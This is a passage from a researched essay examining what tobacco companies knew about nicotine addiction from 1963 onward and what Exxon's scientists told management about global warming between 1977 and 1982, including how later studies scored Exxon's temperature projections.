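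Earlier in the memo, Yeaman's comments show that his credence that smoking contributed to cancer was well above 50%, though he wasn't certain. He wrote that one would hope to prove that nothing in smoke was a cause, "but the odds are greatly against success in that effort". He meant more than that a negative is hard to prove, because he added that "at the best", researchers would probably find some combination of substances in smoke that encouraged cancer or made it more likely. Elsewhere on the same page, Frontline describes him more fairly, as concluding that science would very likely show that cigarettes cause cancer.

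Yeaman wanted the industry to stop repeating "not proven" and to pay for large-scale research into the causes of lung cancer. According to Frontline's *Act I, Scene 2*, he said the industry's existing research committee had been "conceived as a public relations gesture". His case for candour was strategic, arguing that an industry that did real research would be free to attack the Surgeon General's report for its gaps and its reliance on statistics.

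He also suggested a voluntary warning on the packet that excessive use might injure "susceptible persons". He noted that the companies had won all but one of the cases that had reached judgment, because the courts held that smokers had accepted the risk. A printed warning would strengthen that defence. He was less confident about the defence against people who had started smoking before any warning. He wrote that a jury might think such a smoker careless, but decide that the company had "lulled" him and was more to blame because it had failed to make the product safer.

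Yeaman thought that if Griffith's filter worked, the company would have a "strong moral obligation" to share it with competitors. He also looked forward to the "kudos" and expected a successful new product to earn enough to pay for several lost lawsuits.

### The research behind the sentence

Sir Charles Ellis, a nuclear physicist whom BAT had hired as a senior scientist in 1955, did much to interest the company in nicotine. At a company conference in Southampton in 1962, he called nicotine "a very fine drug" and praised smoking as a way of taking it. Project Hippo was BAT's attempt to find out what the drug did in the body. Its second stage, Hippo II, compared nicotine with reserpine, a tranquilliser. *The Cigarette Papers*, a 1996 book by Stanton Glantz and colleagues on the Brown and Williamson documents, explains that the industry feared people would start taking tranquillisers for stress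 instead of smoking.

The extract in Yeaman's memo lists two supposed benefits of nicotine: it strengthened the response of the pituitary and adrenal glands to stress, and it helped regulate body weight. The tranquilliser reserpine did neither, and it suppressed the thyroid and the sex glands. The Battelle scientists judged nicotine "less noxious" than the new tranquillisers in some important respects, though they expressly left out its effects on the heart and blood vessels.

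Neither benefit has much to do with addiction. The link to addiction came from two Battelle researchers, C. Haselbach and O. Libert, who sent BAT a paper called "A Tentative Hypothesis on Nicotine Addiction" in May 1963. They started from the finding that nicotine stimulates the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that controls the pituitary and, through it, the release of stress hormones. They proposed that a new smoker gets this effect from a small dose, but that the hormone system adapts to regular smoking, so the smoker needs more nicotine to get the same effect. According to SourceWatch's *O. Libert*, they added that this need for larger doses was less marked than with morphine. They thought that when a regular smoker stops, the adapted system no longer releases enough of its hormones by itself, and the body then "craves for renewed drug intake" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Battelle Research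 Institute*). In their view, this unconscious desire explained the addiction.

The paper's title calls this a tentative hypothesis. Battelle had evidence that nicotine affected stress hormones, but Haselbach and Libert inferred the rest of the chain, including the craving. Later researchers traced dependence mainly to nicotine's action on the brain's reward circuits, so the two were right that nicotine is addictive but at best partly right about why. Yeaman left out the word "tentative", but he may have had other grounds for his confidence, since anyone who worked at a cigarette company in 1963 had probably watched colleagues try to give up smoking.

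BAT also spent money on the idea. *On the origins of the electronic cigarette* (Risi, 2017) describes Project Ariel, a smoking device that BAT developed between 1962 and 1967. Burning tobacco heated a central tube of nicotine-rich material, and the smoker inhaled the nicotine in fine droplets with much less tar. The inventors filed the first patent on 4 February 1964, less than a month after the Surgeon General's report. According to *The Cigarette Papers*, BAT put the patents in Battelle's name "for security reasons". Frontline reports that BAT gave up the device because its nicotine kick was too strong.

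*The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design* lists a September 1963 Brown and Williamson letter about a programme to control the nicotine in tobacco by breeding the plants, and a 1959 R. J. Reynolds document on smokers' "physiological requirements" for nicotine. All this is good evidence that the companies thought people smoked for the nicotine. It is weaker evidence that they thought smokers couldn't stop, since a coffee company may carefully control the caffeine in its coffee without believing that its customers are addicts.

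### Addiction and habituation in 1964

When Yeaman called nicotine addictive, doctors used two separate terms, *addiction* and *habituation*, for repeated drug use. The World Health Organization (WHO) had defined both. Addiction was a state of "periodic or chronic intoxication" that came from taking a drug repeatedly, while habituation did not require intoxication. The Surgeon General's committee applied these definitions to tobacco in *Characterization of the Tobacco Habit and Beneficial Effects of Tobacco*, a chapter of its 1964 report:

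| | Addiction | Habituation | What the committee found for tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Overpowering need to get the drug by any means | Desire without compulsion | Compulsive in some heavy smokers, for psychological reasons |
| Dose | Tends to rise | Rises little or not at all | Limited, because too much nicotine makes people ill |
| Dependence | Psychological and generally physical | Some psychological, no physical | Psychological only |
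| Harm | To the user and to society | Mainly to the user, if there is any | Mainly to the user |

The committee concluded that smoking was a habituation, and wrote that the facts "indicate clearly the absence of physical dependence". It asked for controlled experiments with nicotine in people, but it did not leave the classification open. Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3* wrongly says that the Surgeon General found too little information to decide whether nicotine was addictive.

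The committee's view of nicotine was closer to Yeaman's than the two labels suggest. It accepted that tobacco without nicotine doesn't satisfy smokers, and it warned that the word "habituation" did not imply that the habit was easy to break. The main factual disagreement was about withdrawal. The committee knew that people who stopped smoking could suffer restlessness, insomnia, anxiety, tremor and poor concentration. But some became agitated and others drowsy, reports of how long the symptoms lasted ranged from days to months, and many heavy smokers stopped suddenly without significant symptoms. The committee thought this resembled the distress of losing any cherished habit rather than the predictable illness that follows withdrawal from morphine.

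Some of the committee's reasons were unrelated to nicotine's pharmacology. Psychiatrists then generally believed that addicts had serious personality defects, and the committee did not want to imply that the 70 million Americans who smoked needed mental care. Another reason was that smokers, unlike heroin addicts, did not commit crimes to get their drug. A reader could therefore accept most of what the committee wrote about nicotine and still call it addictive in the everyday sense. That same year, WHO experts dropped the distinction and recommended the single term "drug dependence".

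### Was the company ahead of outside science?

Some independent researchers had already used the word that the committee rejected. In April 1963, three months before the memo, *Addictive Aspects in Heavy Cigarette Smoking* appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. It compared 15 heavy smokers who stopped abruptly with 11 others who could smoke as they liked. Heart rate and diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between beats) fell in those who stopped. The same changes appeared when the researchers switched smokers from high-nicotine to low-nicotine cigarettes without telling them, which suggests that the cause was the loss of nicotine and not just of a ritual. The researchers concluded that heavy smokers "appear to be true addicts", with mild physical withdrawal. The experiment was small, but it was on human smokers and gave more direct evidence of withdrawal than anything in Battelle's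 hypothesis.

The idea was older than that. In 1942 a doctor named Johnston reported in the *Lancet* that he had injected nicotine into 35 volunteers, including himself. They craved tobacco when he abruptly stopped the injections, according to *Estimates of global research productivity in using nicotine replacement therapy*. The 1964 committee noted that Johnston had used no controls. A 1963 medical article was titled *Aspects of the Cigarette Problem. III. Nicotine Addiction*.

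John Slade, Lisa Bero, Glantz and two colleagues made a stronger claim about the company's lead. In 1995 they analysed Brown and Williamson documents from 1962 to 1984 for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and concluded that the companies understood nicotine well before the general scientific community did. This is plausible for the detailed pharmacology, since few university laboratories were measuring nicotine's effect on stress hormones, and for engineering such as Ariel. It is much less convincing for the basic claim that nicotine is addictive. Yeaman wrote this 25 years before it became official opinion, but a paper available in medical libraries had already said it.

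Yeaman believed, with some confidence, a claim that was true. Outside researchers had already supported it with limited evidence, so the memo does not record a secret discovery, and an expert committee was about to reject the claim. His belief could be called knowledge, but only by a generous standard for good grounds.

The company may still have done wrong by withholding its research. On 3 July 1963, Yeaman sent a cable that read "Submission Battelle or Griffith developments to Surgeon General undesirable". The quoted part includes no reason. Frontline interprets the cable as a decision to withhold the studies, and it is hard to read any other way. Two weeks later, Yeaman wrote of a moral obligation to give rival companies the filter.

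The Battelle papers would probably not have changed the committee's conclusion. They did not describe a withdrawal syndrome in smokers, which the committee wanted to see, and the April paper that did describe one had not persuaded it. But the committee complained that the literature on nicotine was full of "anecdote and hypothesis", and it might well have found unpublished experiments useful. Yeaman knew that the committee was about to advise the public on smoking, so he could have seen that the research might matter to it even without being certain that nicotine was addictive.

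### What changed by 1988, and what Philip Morris's rats did

Over the next 25 years, outside scientists ran the controlled experiments the committee had asked for. In 1967 Benedict Lucchesi, Charles Schuster and George Emley gave nicotine intravenously to five dependent smokers, who then smoked less. By 1981 other researchers had shown that monkeys would work to get nicotine injections. American psychiatrists added tobacco dependence to their diagnostic manual in 1980. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1988) concluded that cigarettes are addicting, that nicotine is the drug responsible, and that the processes of addiction resemble those for heroin and cocaine.

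The definition of addiction had changed along with the evidence. In 1988 the U.S. Surgeon General's main criteria were whether people use a drug compulsively, whether it acts on the mind, and whether its effects make them take it again. Intoxication and harm to society were no longer criteria. The official answers of 1964 and 1988 therefore differ partly because the definition changed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to what the companies had hidden.

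People inside the companies used different words in those years. In a 1972 memo quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, Claude Teague, the R. J. Reynolds chemist who had surveyed the cancer literature in 1953, described nicotine as "both habituating and unique" and the industry as selling "attractive dosage forms" of it. "Habituating" was also the Surgeon General's term. That November Raymond Fagan, a scientist at Philip Morris, went further, writing that it "sounds like at the moment" cigarettes are addicting and that the confirmed smoker reacts like any drug addict, according to SourceWatch's *Electromyographic Studies of Muscle Relaxation in Smokers*. Another Philip Morris scientist had asked in 1969 whether the company really wanted to present smoke as a drug. "It is, of course," he added, but he feared what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might do if the idea spread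 outside the company.

In the early 1980s Philip Morris employed two psychologists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, to study how nicotine affects behaviour. They let rats press a lever for an intravenous dose of nicotine. The rats pressed much more often for nicotine than for salt water, which is a standard sign that a drug could be abused. DeNoble and Mele also found tolerance, meaning that rats used to nicotine responded less to the same dose. They did not find physical dependence when they took the nicotine away, and Philip Morris later relied on this in its defence.

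A lawyer at Shook, Hardy and Bacon, one of the industry's main law firms, reviewed the tolerance work for Philip Morris. He warned that it had "undesirable implications for smoking and health litigation", because people often cite tolerance as a sign of addiction, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*. The firm had already advised the industry's trade association that addiction was the most potent weapon a smoker's lawyer could have, according to a 1980 memo reproduced in SourceWatch's *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue*. The companies' usual defence was that smokers freely chose to keep smoking, and a jury would be less likely to accept this about an addict.

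DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that Philip Morris had made him withdraw a paper on the rats in 1983, after a journal had accepted it, and had closed the laboratory in 1984. Published work on monkeys already pointed the same way by then, so outside scientists lost a useful confirmation but not the basic finding. The case against Philip Morris is still stronger here than the case against Yeaman in 1963, because the company had results from its own controlled experiments, its lawyers had explained why those results were dangerous, and it stopped the people producing them.

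### "I believe nicotine is not addictive"

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Henry Waxman's subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Whether they lied depends on what each of them meant by "addictive".

*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts how Philip Morris defended its position that year before an FDA advisory committee. The company argued that scientists did not agree on a definition of addiction, so whether a drug was addictive was mostly a matter of opinion. On the traditional definition, a drug had to cause intoxication, withdrawal and tolerance, and smoking doesn't intoxicate. The Surgeon General's committee had applied a similar test in 1964, so an executive could have held the view sincerely. But the WHO had given up that test thirty years earlier, and the members of Congress who asked the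 question wanted to know whether smokers found it hard to stop. Even a sincere answer based on the old definition could have misled nearly everyone who heard it.

People also really disagreed about how much of the habit was due to nicotine. In a 1995 slide deck, staff at Philip Morris called nicotine "but one of the determinants of smoking behavior", and they later pointed out that nicotine replacement often fails and that some people smoke regularly for years without becoming dependent. *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, a commentary on the Surgeon General's 2010 report, likewise rejects the conclusion that nicotine is the drug that causes the addiction. These doubts are about which parts of smoking make it hard to give up, so they don't support telling Congress that there was no addiction.

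Thomas Sandefur, who testified for Brown and Williamson, was in the most awkward position, because his company's chief lawyer had written the opposite of his testimony 31 years before. The memo was among the papers that the company's outside lawyers had been sorting since 1988, but that doesn't establish that Sandefur had read it. He hardly needed to, since the Surgeon General's conclusion had been public for six years and he had scientists he could ask. The published science is therefore stronger evidence against him than Yeaman's memo, which mainly makes it harder for the company to say that the idea was new or foreign to it.

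Federal prosecutors investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them. It is hard to prove that someone lied about what he believed, particularly when the key word, "addictive", has more than one definition. Liggett conceded in 1997 that smoking is addictive, and Philip Morris did so publicly on 13 October 1999.

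## What did Exxon's scientists tell management between 1977 and 1982?

In 1977 one of Exxon's scientists told its top executives that burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet. Over the next five years other staff repeated this to managers in memos and reports, with growing confidence. The staff were much less sure how large the warming would be, when anyone would notice it and how much damage it would do. Most of them also thought there was time for more research before the world needed to burn less oil and coal.

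The attorney general of Massachusetts, who is suing ExxonMobil, used several of these memos and reports to argue that the company had long known of the danger. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, filed in December 2020 by one of ExxonMobil's lawyers, lists passages that the attorney general left out. Anderson attached the documents, so readers can check what each side omitted.

### Black's briefing

James Black was scientific advisor in the Products Research Division of Exxon Research and Engineering, the company's research subsidiary. Inside Climate News' *James F. Black* describes him as one of Exxon's top technical people. In July 1977 he briefed the parent company's Management Committee, the most senior audience for any of this work. He spoke from slides, without a prepared text. The words people now quote come from an updated talk he gave in May 1978 and dictated soon afterwards. Black explained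 this in a covering letter to a vice president of the subsidiary (Black 1978, *The Greenhouse Effect*).

Climate Files' *1978 Exxon Memo on Greenhouse Effect for Exxon Corporation Management Committee*, a page in an online document archive, treats the 1978 text as the 1977 talk. Black probably made the same main points in both. But in the 1978 text he cited papers from August 1977 to May 1978, so the executives can't have heard about those at the briefing.

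The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Exxon* reproduces a press account centered on Black's best-known line, that there was "general scientific agreement" that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the "most likely manner" in which people were influencing the climate. This ranks carbon dioxide above other human influences, but it doesn't mean scientists agreed that the world had already warmed. Black wrote that the increase in carbon dioxide so far was too small for its effect to be distinguished from normal variation.

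Black wrote that the best available model predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm most of the earth by about 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. In one published scenario, carbon dioxide would reach twice its pre-industrial level around 2075, and Exxon's planners expected fossil fuel use to grow at nearly the rate that scenario assumed. Some countries would benefit from the change in rainfall, while others might see their farm output "reduced or destroyed". Black reported that people had five to ten years before the need for "hard decisions" about energy might become critical.

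He was frank about the models' weaknesses. The model he relied on held cloud cover fixed and treated the ocean as a swamp that stored no heat. He also mentioned the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's suggestion that climate might jump unpredictably between apparently stable states. But he warned that there was "no guarantee that better knowledge will lessen rather than augment the severity" of the predictions.

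Black's other large doubt was about where the extra carbon dioxide came from. He reported that scientific opinion "overwhelmingly" favoured fossil fuels as the source, but several biologists argued that cleared forests had released at least half as much. If they were right, the oceans and plants must be absorbing more carbon than anyone had thought, and future levels would rise more slowly. Oceanographers denied that the oceans could absorb so much. Exxon's reviewers still hadn't settled the question in 1982, but by then they expected fossil fuels to matter far more than forests in future, so the dispute affected estimates of past emissions more than the forecast.

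Exxon took the problem seriously enough to pay for research. Garvey (2019), a former employee who testified to Congress, recalled that Black and his colleague Henry Shaw had raised the issue with the corporation, and that Exxon committed to a significant research effort in 1978. It used tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the oceans. Exxon staff proposed working on the greenhouse effect and other environmental questions partly to "influence possible legislation" (Exxon, 1979).

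### Knisely's carbon limits

In 1979 Steve Knisely, the summer intern, asked how much fossil fuel the world could burn if it decided to keep carbon dioxide below a given level. His study went to R. L. Hirsch that October, with copies to nine other people, including Black and Shaw.

Knisely assumed that half of all carbon dioxide emissions stay in the air. On that basis, the world could burn only about a fifth of its recoverable fossil fuel before the concentration doubled. He estimated that non-fossil sources would supply the equivalent of 45 billion barrels of oil in 2025 if nobody restricted emissions. To keep the concentration below 440 parts per million (ppm), which he assumed was relatively safe, they would have to supply 110 billion. The difference was equivalent to the output of almost 7,000 large nuclear power plants.

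He called the potential problem "great and urgent". He then said that too little was known to recommend a major change in energy use, and that only a better understanding of the carbon cycle would show "if a problem truly exists". Anderson leaves out "great and urgent" by starting his quotation at the next sentence, which begins "Too little is known". Anderson also complains, fairly, that the attorney general attributed the study to ExxonMobil without saying that an intern wrote it.

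Knisely's evidence about damage was much weaker than his carbon calculations. It came from a 1969 article, which predicted that a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise sea level by four feet and leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free for half the year. The article also suggested that melting polar ice might shift enough weight on the earth's crust to set off earthquakes and eruptions. Knisely presented all this as one view and said scientists were not unanimous. W. L. Ferrall, who forwarded the study, wrote that models predicted "dramatic" changes within 75 years, but that it was not obvious "whether these changes would be all bad or all good".

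### The Charney estimate

The most important number in the later papers was *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in global average temperature if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the climate models and estimated this rise at 3.0 ± 1.5°C. Jules Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chaired the panel, and Exxon's staff repeated its estimate from 1980 onwards.

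The top of this range, 4.5°C, is three times the bottom, but even the bottom is well above zero. For comparison, Black had reported that average temperatures in England had varied by only about 0.7°C either way over the past thousand years. So a scientist could truthfully say that the models were very uncertain and still be almost sure that a doubling would change the climate.

None of the Exxon papers gives the probability that the true figure lay inside the range. A few scientists expected much less warming, and Exxon's staff knew of calculations as low as 0.25°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1980 two of the staff wrote that scientists did not hold those calculations "in high regard".

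The word "eventual" in the definition matters because the oceans take a long time to warm. Charney's panel thought the deep ocean would take up more heat than existing models estimated, which could delay the warming by a few decades. Such a delay gives people more time before they feel the effects, but by then more warming is already on the way.

### Shaw and McCall's forecast, 1980

Shaw, who ran the tanker project, wrote a "technological forecast" of the greenhouse effect with P. P. McCall. He sent a draft to a colleague, T. K. Kett, on 18 December 1980, before McCall had reviewed it. Shaw and McCall expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2060 and thought a warming of 3 ± 1.5°C "most likely". They wrote that changes in rainfall and evaporation would have a "dramatic impact" on soil moisture, and so on farming. If the land-based ice in Antarctica melted, the sea could rise by about 5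 metres and flood Florida and Washington, D.C., although they reported estimates that the West Antarctic ice sheet would take from hundreds of years to a thousand to melt.

Shaw and McCall wrote in this paper that participants in a government-sponsored workshop felt the problem was "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine". According to Anderson, the attorney general claimed that Exxon had described the impacts as akin to threats such as "nuclear holocaust or world famine", which reverses the paper's meaning.

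The original is not very reassuring, because a problem can be extremely serious and still be less bad than nuclear war. The workshop was more reassuring about cost. Participants thought society could adapt, and that the measures they had tested would take no more than a few percent of US economic output in the middle of the 21st century.

Anderson's extract from the same paper is also selective. He quotes Shaw and McCall's remark that Charney's panel had found "major uncertainties" in the models. He leaves out the next sentences, which explained that these uncertainties centred on how much heat the oceans could hold, and that the likely effect was a delay of a few decades. A reader of the extract could easily think the panel doubted there would be any warming.

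Two weeks earlier, Shaw had edited the draft findings of a workshop held by the National Commission on Air Quality. He crossed out a statement that warming "almost surely will occur" if carbon dioxide kept rising. The draft also said that warming of 3 ± 1.5°C "will probably result from" a doubling of carbon dioxide. He changed this to "the best estimate that can be made" and added that the state of the art was "quite rudimentary". These edits all lower the stated confidence, although his own forecast that month used the same range. But he left in a finding that controls would probably come "too late to be effective" if governments delayed them until they could detect a change in climate. The attorney general cites this as something Exxon knew. It was the workshop's finding, but Shaw had read it and edited the text around it.

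In May 1981 Shaw wrote a preliminary statement of Exxon's position for Edward David, the president of Exxon Research and Engineering. According to Climate Files, he said that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could warm the world by 3°C, shift rainfall and farming, and melt polar ice. He said this could happen within 100 years, which he thought was "sufficient time to study the problem before corrective action is required".

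### "Well short of catastrophic"

That summer Morey O'Loughlin, a senior vice president, asked David whether the company's forecasts of fossil fuel use up to 2030 were realistic given the greenhouse problem. Werner Glass, who had to write the reply, sent a draft to four colleagues. He admitted that he had done no calculations and was relying on what he thought he had heard them say. In the draft he called predictions "highly speculative". He wrote that the most credible models showed measurable changes by 2030, but that these were "well short of catastrophic" and probably too small to justify uneconomic changes in energy supply.

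Roger Cohen, the director of the Theoretical and Mathematical Sciences Laboratory, replied on 18 August that this might be "too reassuring". He agreed that it was the best guess for effects people would observe in 2030, but he thought it "distinctly possible" that the same fuel use would later have catastrophic effects, at least for a substantial fraction of the world's population. He explained that the climate in 2030 might still be adjusting to gases people had already released, with much larger effects to come, perhaps decades later.

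One sentence in Cohen's memo contains both the possible catastrophe, which the attorney general quoted, and the best guess, which Anderson quoted. Inside Climate News quotes both, but it also says that by 1981 Exxon's researchers had concluded that catastrophic effects could come within the first half of the 21st century. Cohen's memo is weak support for that date because he put those effects after 2030, perhaps decades after. The wording also varies between copies of the memo. Climate Files' *1981 Exxon Memo on Possible Consequences of Emissions from Fossil Fuel Consumption* quotes him as writing only "possible", which sounds less worried than "distinctly possible".

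Cohen also thought it very likely that people would "unambiguously recognize the threat by the year 2000", as models improved and measurements began to confirm the effect. He asked Glass to add a paragraph about delayed effects. Cohen addressed his memo to Glass, so it doesn't by itself show that O'Loughlin received the warning.

The best guess and the warning are compatible. If Cohen thought there was, say, a 20% chance of later catastrophe, his best guess would still be that it wouldn't happen. But someone planning the world's energy supply would want to know about a chance that large, and Glass's draft left out the possibility of catastrophe.

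### What was unanimous in 1982?

In September 1982 Cohen summarised the findings of Exxon's own climate modelling group in a letter to A. M. Natkin at the parent company's Office of Science and Technology, with copies to David and others. He wrote that a "clear scientific consensus" had emerged that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would raise the average temperature by 3.0 ± 1.5°C. He cited a second National Research Council assessment, which had just appeared.

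He then wrote that there was "unanimous agreement" among scientists that a temperature increase of this magnitude would significantly change the climate, including rainfall. On the next page he emphasised that the prediction of warming "is not unanimous". He meant that scientists all agreed about the effects of such warming, but not about whether it would happen.

Inside Climate News puts the heading "Unanimous Agreement" over a passage that begins with the consensus on 3°C, which encourages readers to think the unanimous agreement was on that figure. The article does later describe the main dissenter, Reginald Newell of MIT. Newell argued that extra heat at the equator mostly evaporates water instead of raising the temperature, so doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by less than about 1°C.

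Anderson quotes the "not unanimous" passage but omits that Exxon's researchers then tested Newell's mechanism in a simple climate model. They found that it limited warming at the equator, but the poles warmed more to compensate, and the global average stayed well inside the consensus range. This was the objection Cohen took most seriously, so his own group's result must have made him more confident that substantial warming would come, although he still wrote that no measurable change in climate had yet occurred.

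The letter is also evidence that Exxon was not hiding a discovery. Cohen attached a timetable for presenting and publishing the results, and wrote that withholding them would breach the company's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". He also gave a practical reason to continue the research, that it would give Exxon the credentials to "speak with authority".

### The primer for managers

Marvin Glaser, manager of Environmental Affairs Programs at Exxon Research and Engineering, sent the greenhouse primer to David, Cohen and others on 12 November 1982. Glaser (1982), in *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, wrote that the material had gone widely to Exxon management. Inside Climate News quotes his instruction not to distribute it outside the company, but omits the sentence before it, in which he wrote that recipients could use the material "as a basis for discussing the issue with outsiders".

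The primer consisted of a two-page summary and an April 1982 technical review by the subsidiary's planning staff, who listed the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet among "potentially catastrophic events that must be considered". The summary said that preventing the greenhouse effect would require "major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", and that some scientific groups feared the effects might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure them. It also said that serious problems were unlikely before the late 21st century, and that significant changes in energy use would be "premature" because they could harm the world's economies.

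The reviewers' own material makes it harder to believe there was so much time. They thought a new energy technology would need about 50 years to win half the market. They also discussed a draft study by David Rose and others, from MIT and the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which recommended developing non-fossil energy vigorously and as soon as possible. According to Rose, non-fossil energy would have to grow 6 to 9% a year for 40 or 50 years to hold carbon dioxide to 500 to 700 ppm. Exxon's reviewers called his assumptions reasonable but thought the study biased towards faster development of non-fossil energy. If replacing fossil fuels takes half a century, waiting until the effects are obvious is risky. The reviewers may still have thought the risk worth taking, since they were unsure of the damage and expected early cuts to be very costly.

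### Two estimates of warming in one document

The primer's "best estimate" was that doubling the current carbon dioxide level would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming. The reviewers inferred this range from the fact that most scientists had not yet detected any warming, rather than from a climate model.

They assumed that natural fluctuations would hide any warming of less than 0.5°C. Then they asked how strong the greenhouse effect would have to be for warming to reach that threshold in 1979, when carbon dioxide stood at 337 ppm, or in 2000, when they expected 375 ppm. The answer also depended on the level before industrialisation, for which they tried 265 and 295 ppm. The last column here follows from their figures:

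| Pre-industrial level | Warming reaches 0.5°C in | Total rise when carbon dioxide is twice its 1979 level | Rise for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 ppm | 1979 | 1.9°C | 1.4°C |
| 295 ppm | 1979 | 3.1°C | 2.6°C |
| 265 ppm | 2000 | 1.3°C | 1.0°C |
| 295 ppm | 2000 | 1.7°C | 1.4°C |

The range of 1.3 to 3.1°C therefore includes warming since before the industrial revolution. Expressed as a climate sensitivity, the range would be about 1.0 to 2.6°C. The reviewers noted that their estimate was considerably lower than the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

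The method has a serious weakness because it assumes that the air warms as soon as carbon dioxide rises, whereas the reviewers themselves thought the oceans would delay the warming by about 20 years. With such a delay, sensitivity could be much higher even though no warming was detectable in 1979. The reviewers stated this limitation in the review but not in its two-page summary, the part a busy executive was most likely to read.

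For their projections of future temperature, the same reviewers used the outside estimate. They expected carbon dioxide to reach 450 ppm in 2030, with the world 1.25°C warmer than in 1979, and 640 ppm in 2080, with the world 2.78°C warmer. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so one can recover the climate sensitivity *S* from any two points on their curve by dividing the extra warming by the number of doublings between them:

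*S* = (2.78 − 1.25) / log₂(640/450) = 1.53 / 0.51 ≈ 3.0°C.

By the same rule, a rise from 450 to 600 ppm, which is about 0.4 of a doubling, would add roughly 1.2°C.

The 3.0°C figure was not Exxon's own finding, because the reviewers assumed it from the start and the calculation only returned the number they had put in. It does show which estimate they were willing to plan with. The key assumption was available to anyone who read the scientific literature, which limits how much credit or blame Exxon deserves for the curve's later accuracy.

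Most of what managers learned from these papers was summarised research from outside Exxon, as Black had said of his own talk. By the end of 1982, managers could not reasonably have thought that their scientists considered warming unlikely. But their staff had told them roughly that its size was unknown, that catastrophe was a remote possibility and that nothing needed to be done yet, so they could have believed all of that. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the papers' wording.

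| Question | What Exxon's staff wrote | How confident they seem to have been |
|---|---|---|
| Will more carbon dioxide warm the earth? | There is a clear consensus that it will, with a few dissenters | Very confident, probably 90% or more by 1982 |
| How much? | 3.0 ± 1.5°C for a doubling, or 1.3 to 3.1°C in the primer's summary | Confident that it was more than zero, but unsure by a factor of about three |
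| When? | Carbon dioxide doubles between about 2050 and 2090; warming is detectable around 2000, or perhaps not until 2020 | Fairly confident that it would happen in the 21st century, unsure by several decades |
| How much damage? | Rainfall and farming will change; some regions may gain; later catastrophe is "distinctly possible" | Confident of significant change, very unsure who would lose and how badly |
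| What should anyone do? | Preventing it would take major cuts in fossil fuel use, but making them now would be premature | Fairly confident that there was time, on weaker evidence than they had for the warming itself |

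## How accurate were Exxon's projections, and does accuracy prove knowledge?

Several of the Exxon papers contain graphs of expected warming that can now be compared with the temperatures that followed. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, made this comparison using a graph from Supran and Oreskes' 2017 study. The match was so close that he posted it on Twitter, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*.

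One striking match proves little, because people share the graphs that fit and ignore the rest. Rahmstorf then joined Supran and Oreskes to look for all of Exxon's projections, and *Science* published their paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, in January 2023. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists from 1982 to 2014, and kept only those that gave paths for both future temperature and carbon dioxide. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003 qualified. These twelve documents contain 16 projections, because some have separate curves for high, low and central levels of carbon dioxide.

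Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16 projections. As far as Supran and colleagues know, Exxon staff produced one of the 12 on their own, the 1982 curve in the primer for managers. The other 11 came from models that Exxon's scientists developed with academics. The remaining four were outside projections that company scientists repeated.

### How to score an old forecast

Supran and colleagues took their method from *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, which tested the forecasts of academic and government scientists. The simpler of the two tests compares forecast and measured warming over time. For each projection, it fits a straight line to the forecast temperatures, from the year of the document to 2019 or the end of the forecast, and compares the line's slope with that of a line through the measured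 temperatures.

A forecaster who understands the climate well can still do badly on this test, because future emissions depend on economies and politics. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen presented three scenarios to Congress, and the one he thought most plausible overstated later warming by about 54%. Hausfather and colleagues found that much of the error came from overestimating future emissions of methane and other gases.

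The second test corrects for this by comparing warming with *radiative forcing*, the change in the earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. If carbon dioxide rises from *C₀* to *C*, the forcing is

Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C₀*),

which comes to about 3.7 for a doubling. Dividing the warming Δ*T* by the forcing and scaling the result up to a doubling gives the *implied transient climate response*:

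iTCR = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*.

Suppose someone forecasts that carbon dioxide will rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and that the world will warm by 0.5°C. The forcing is 5.35 × ln(410/340), or about 1.0 watt per square metre, so the implied response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 1.85°C. The same model's climate sensitivity would be higher, because it includes the warming still to come as the oceans heat up.

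Under either test, Supran and colleagues called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They widened the interval if the Exxon document gave error bars, so a projection reported with more uncertainty was more likely to pass.

They also calculated a *skill score*, which measures how much better a projection did than a forecast of no change:

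skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of a forecast of no change).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world warms by 0.18°C per decade. A forecast of no change is wrong by 0.18. A forecast of 0.24 is wrong by 0.06 and scores 1 − 0.06/0.18, or 67%. A forecast of 0.12 gets the same score, so 67% means an error of about a third of the true warming, in either direction. Any forecast between zero and twice the true warming gets a positive score. A forecast of 0.40 is wrong by 0.22 and scores −22%, which is worse than predicting no change.

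### What the scores were

| | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with measurements | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Separate graphs and tables consistent with measurements | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average skill, all 16 projections | 67% | 67% |
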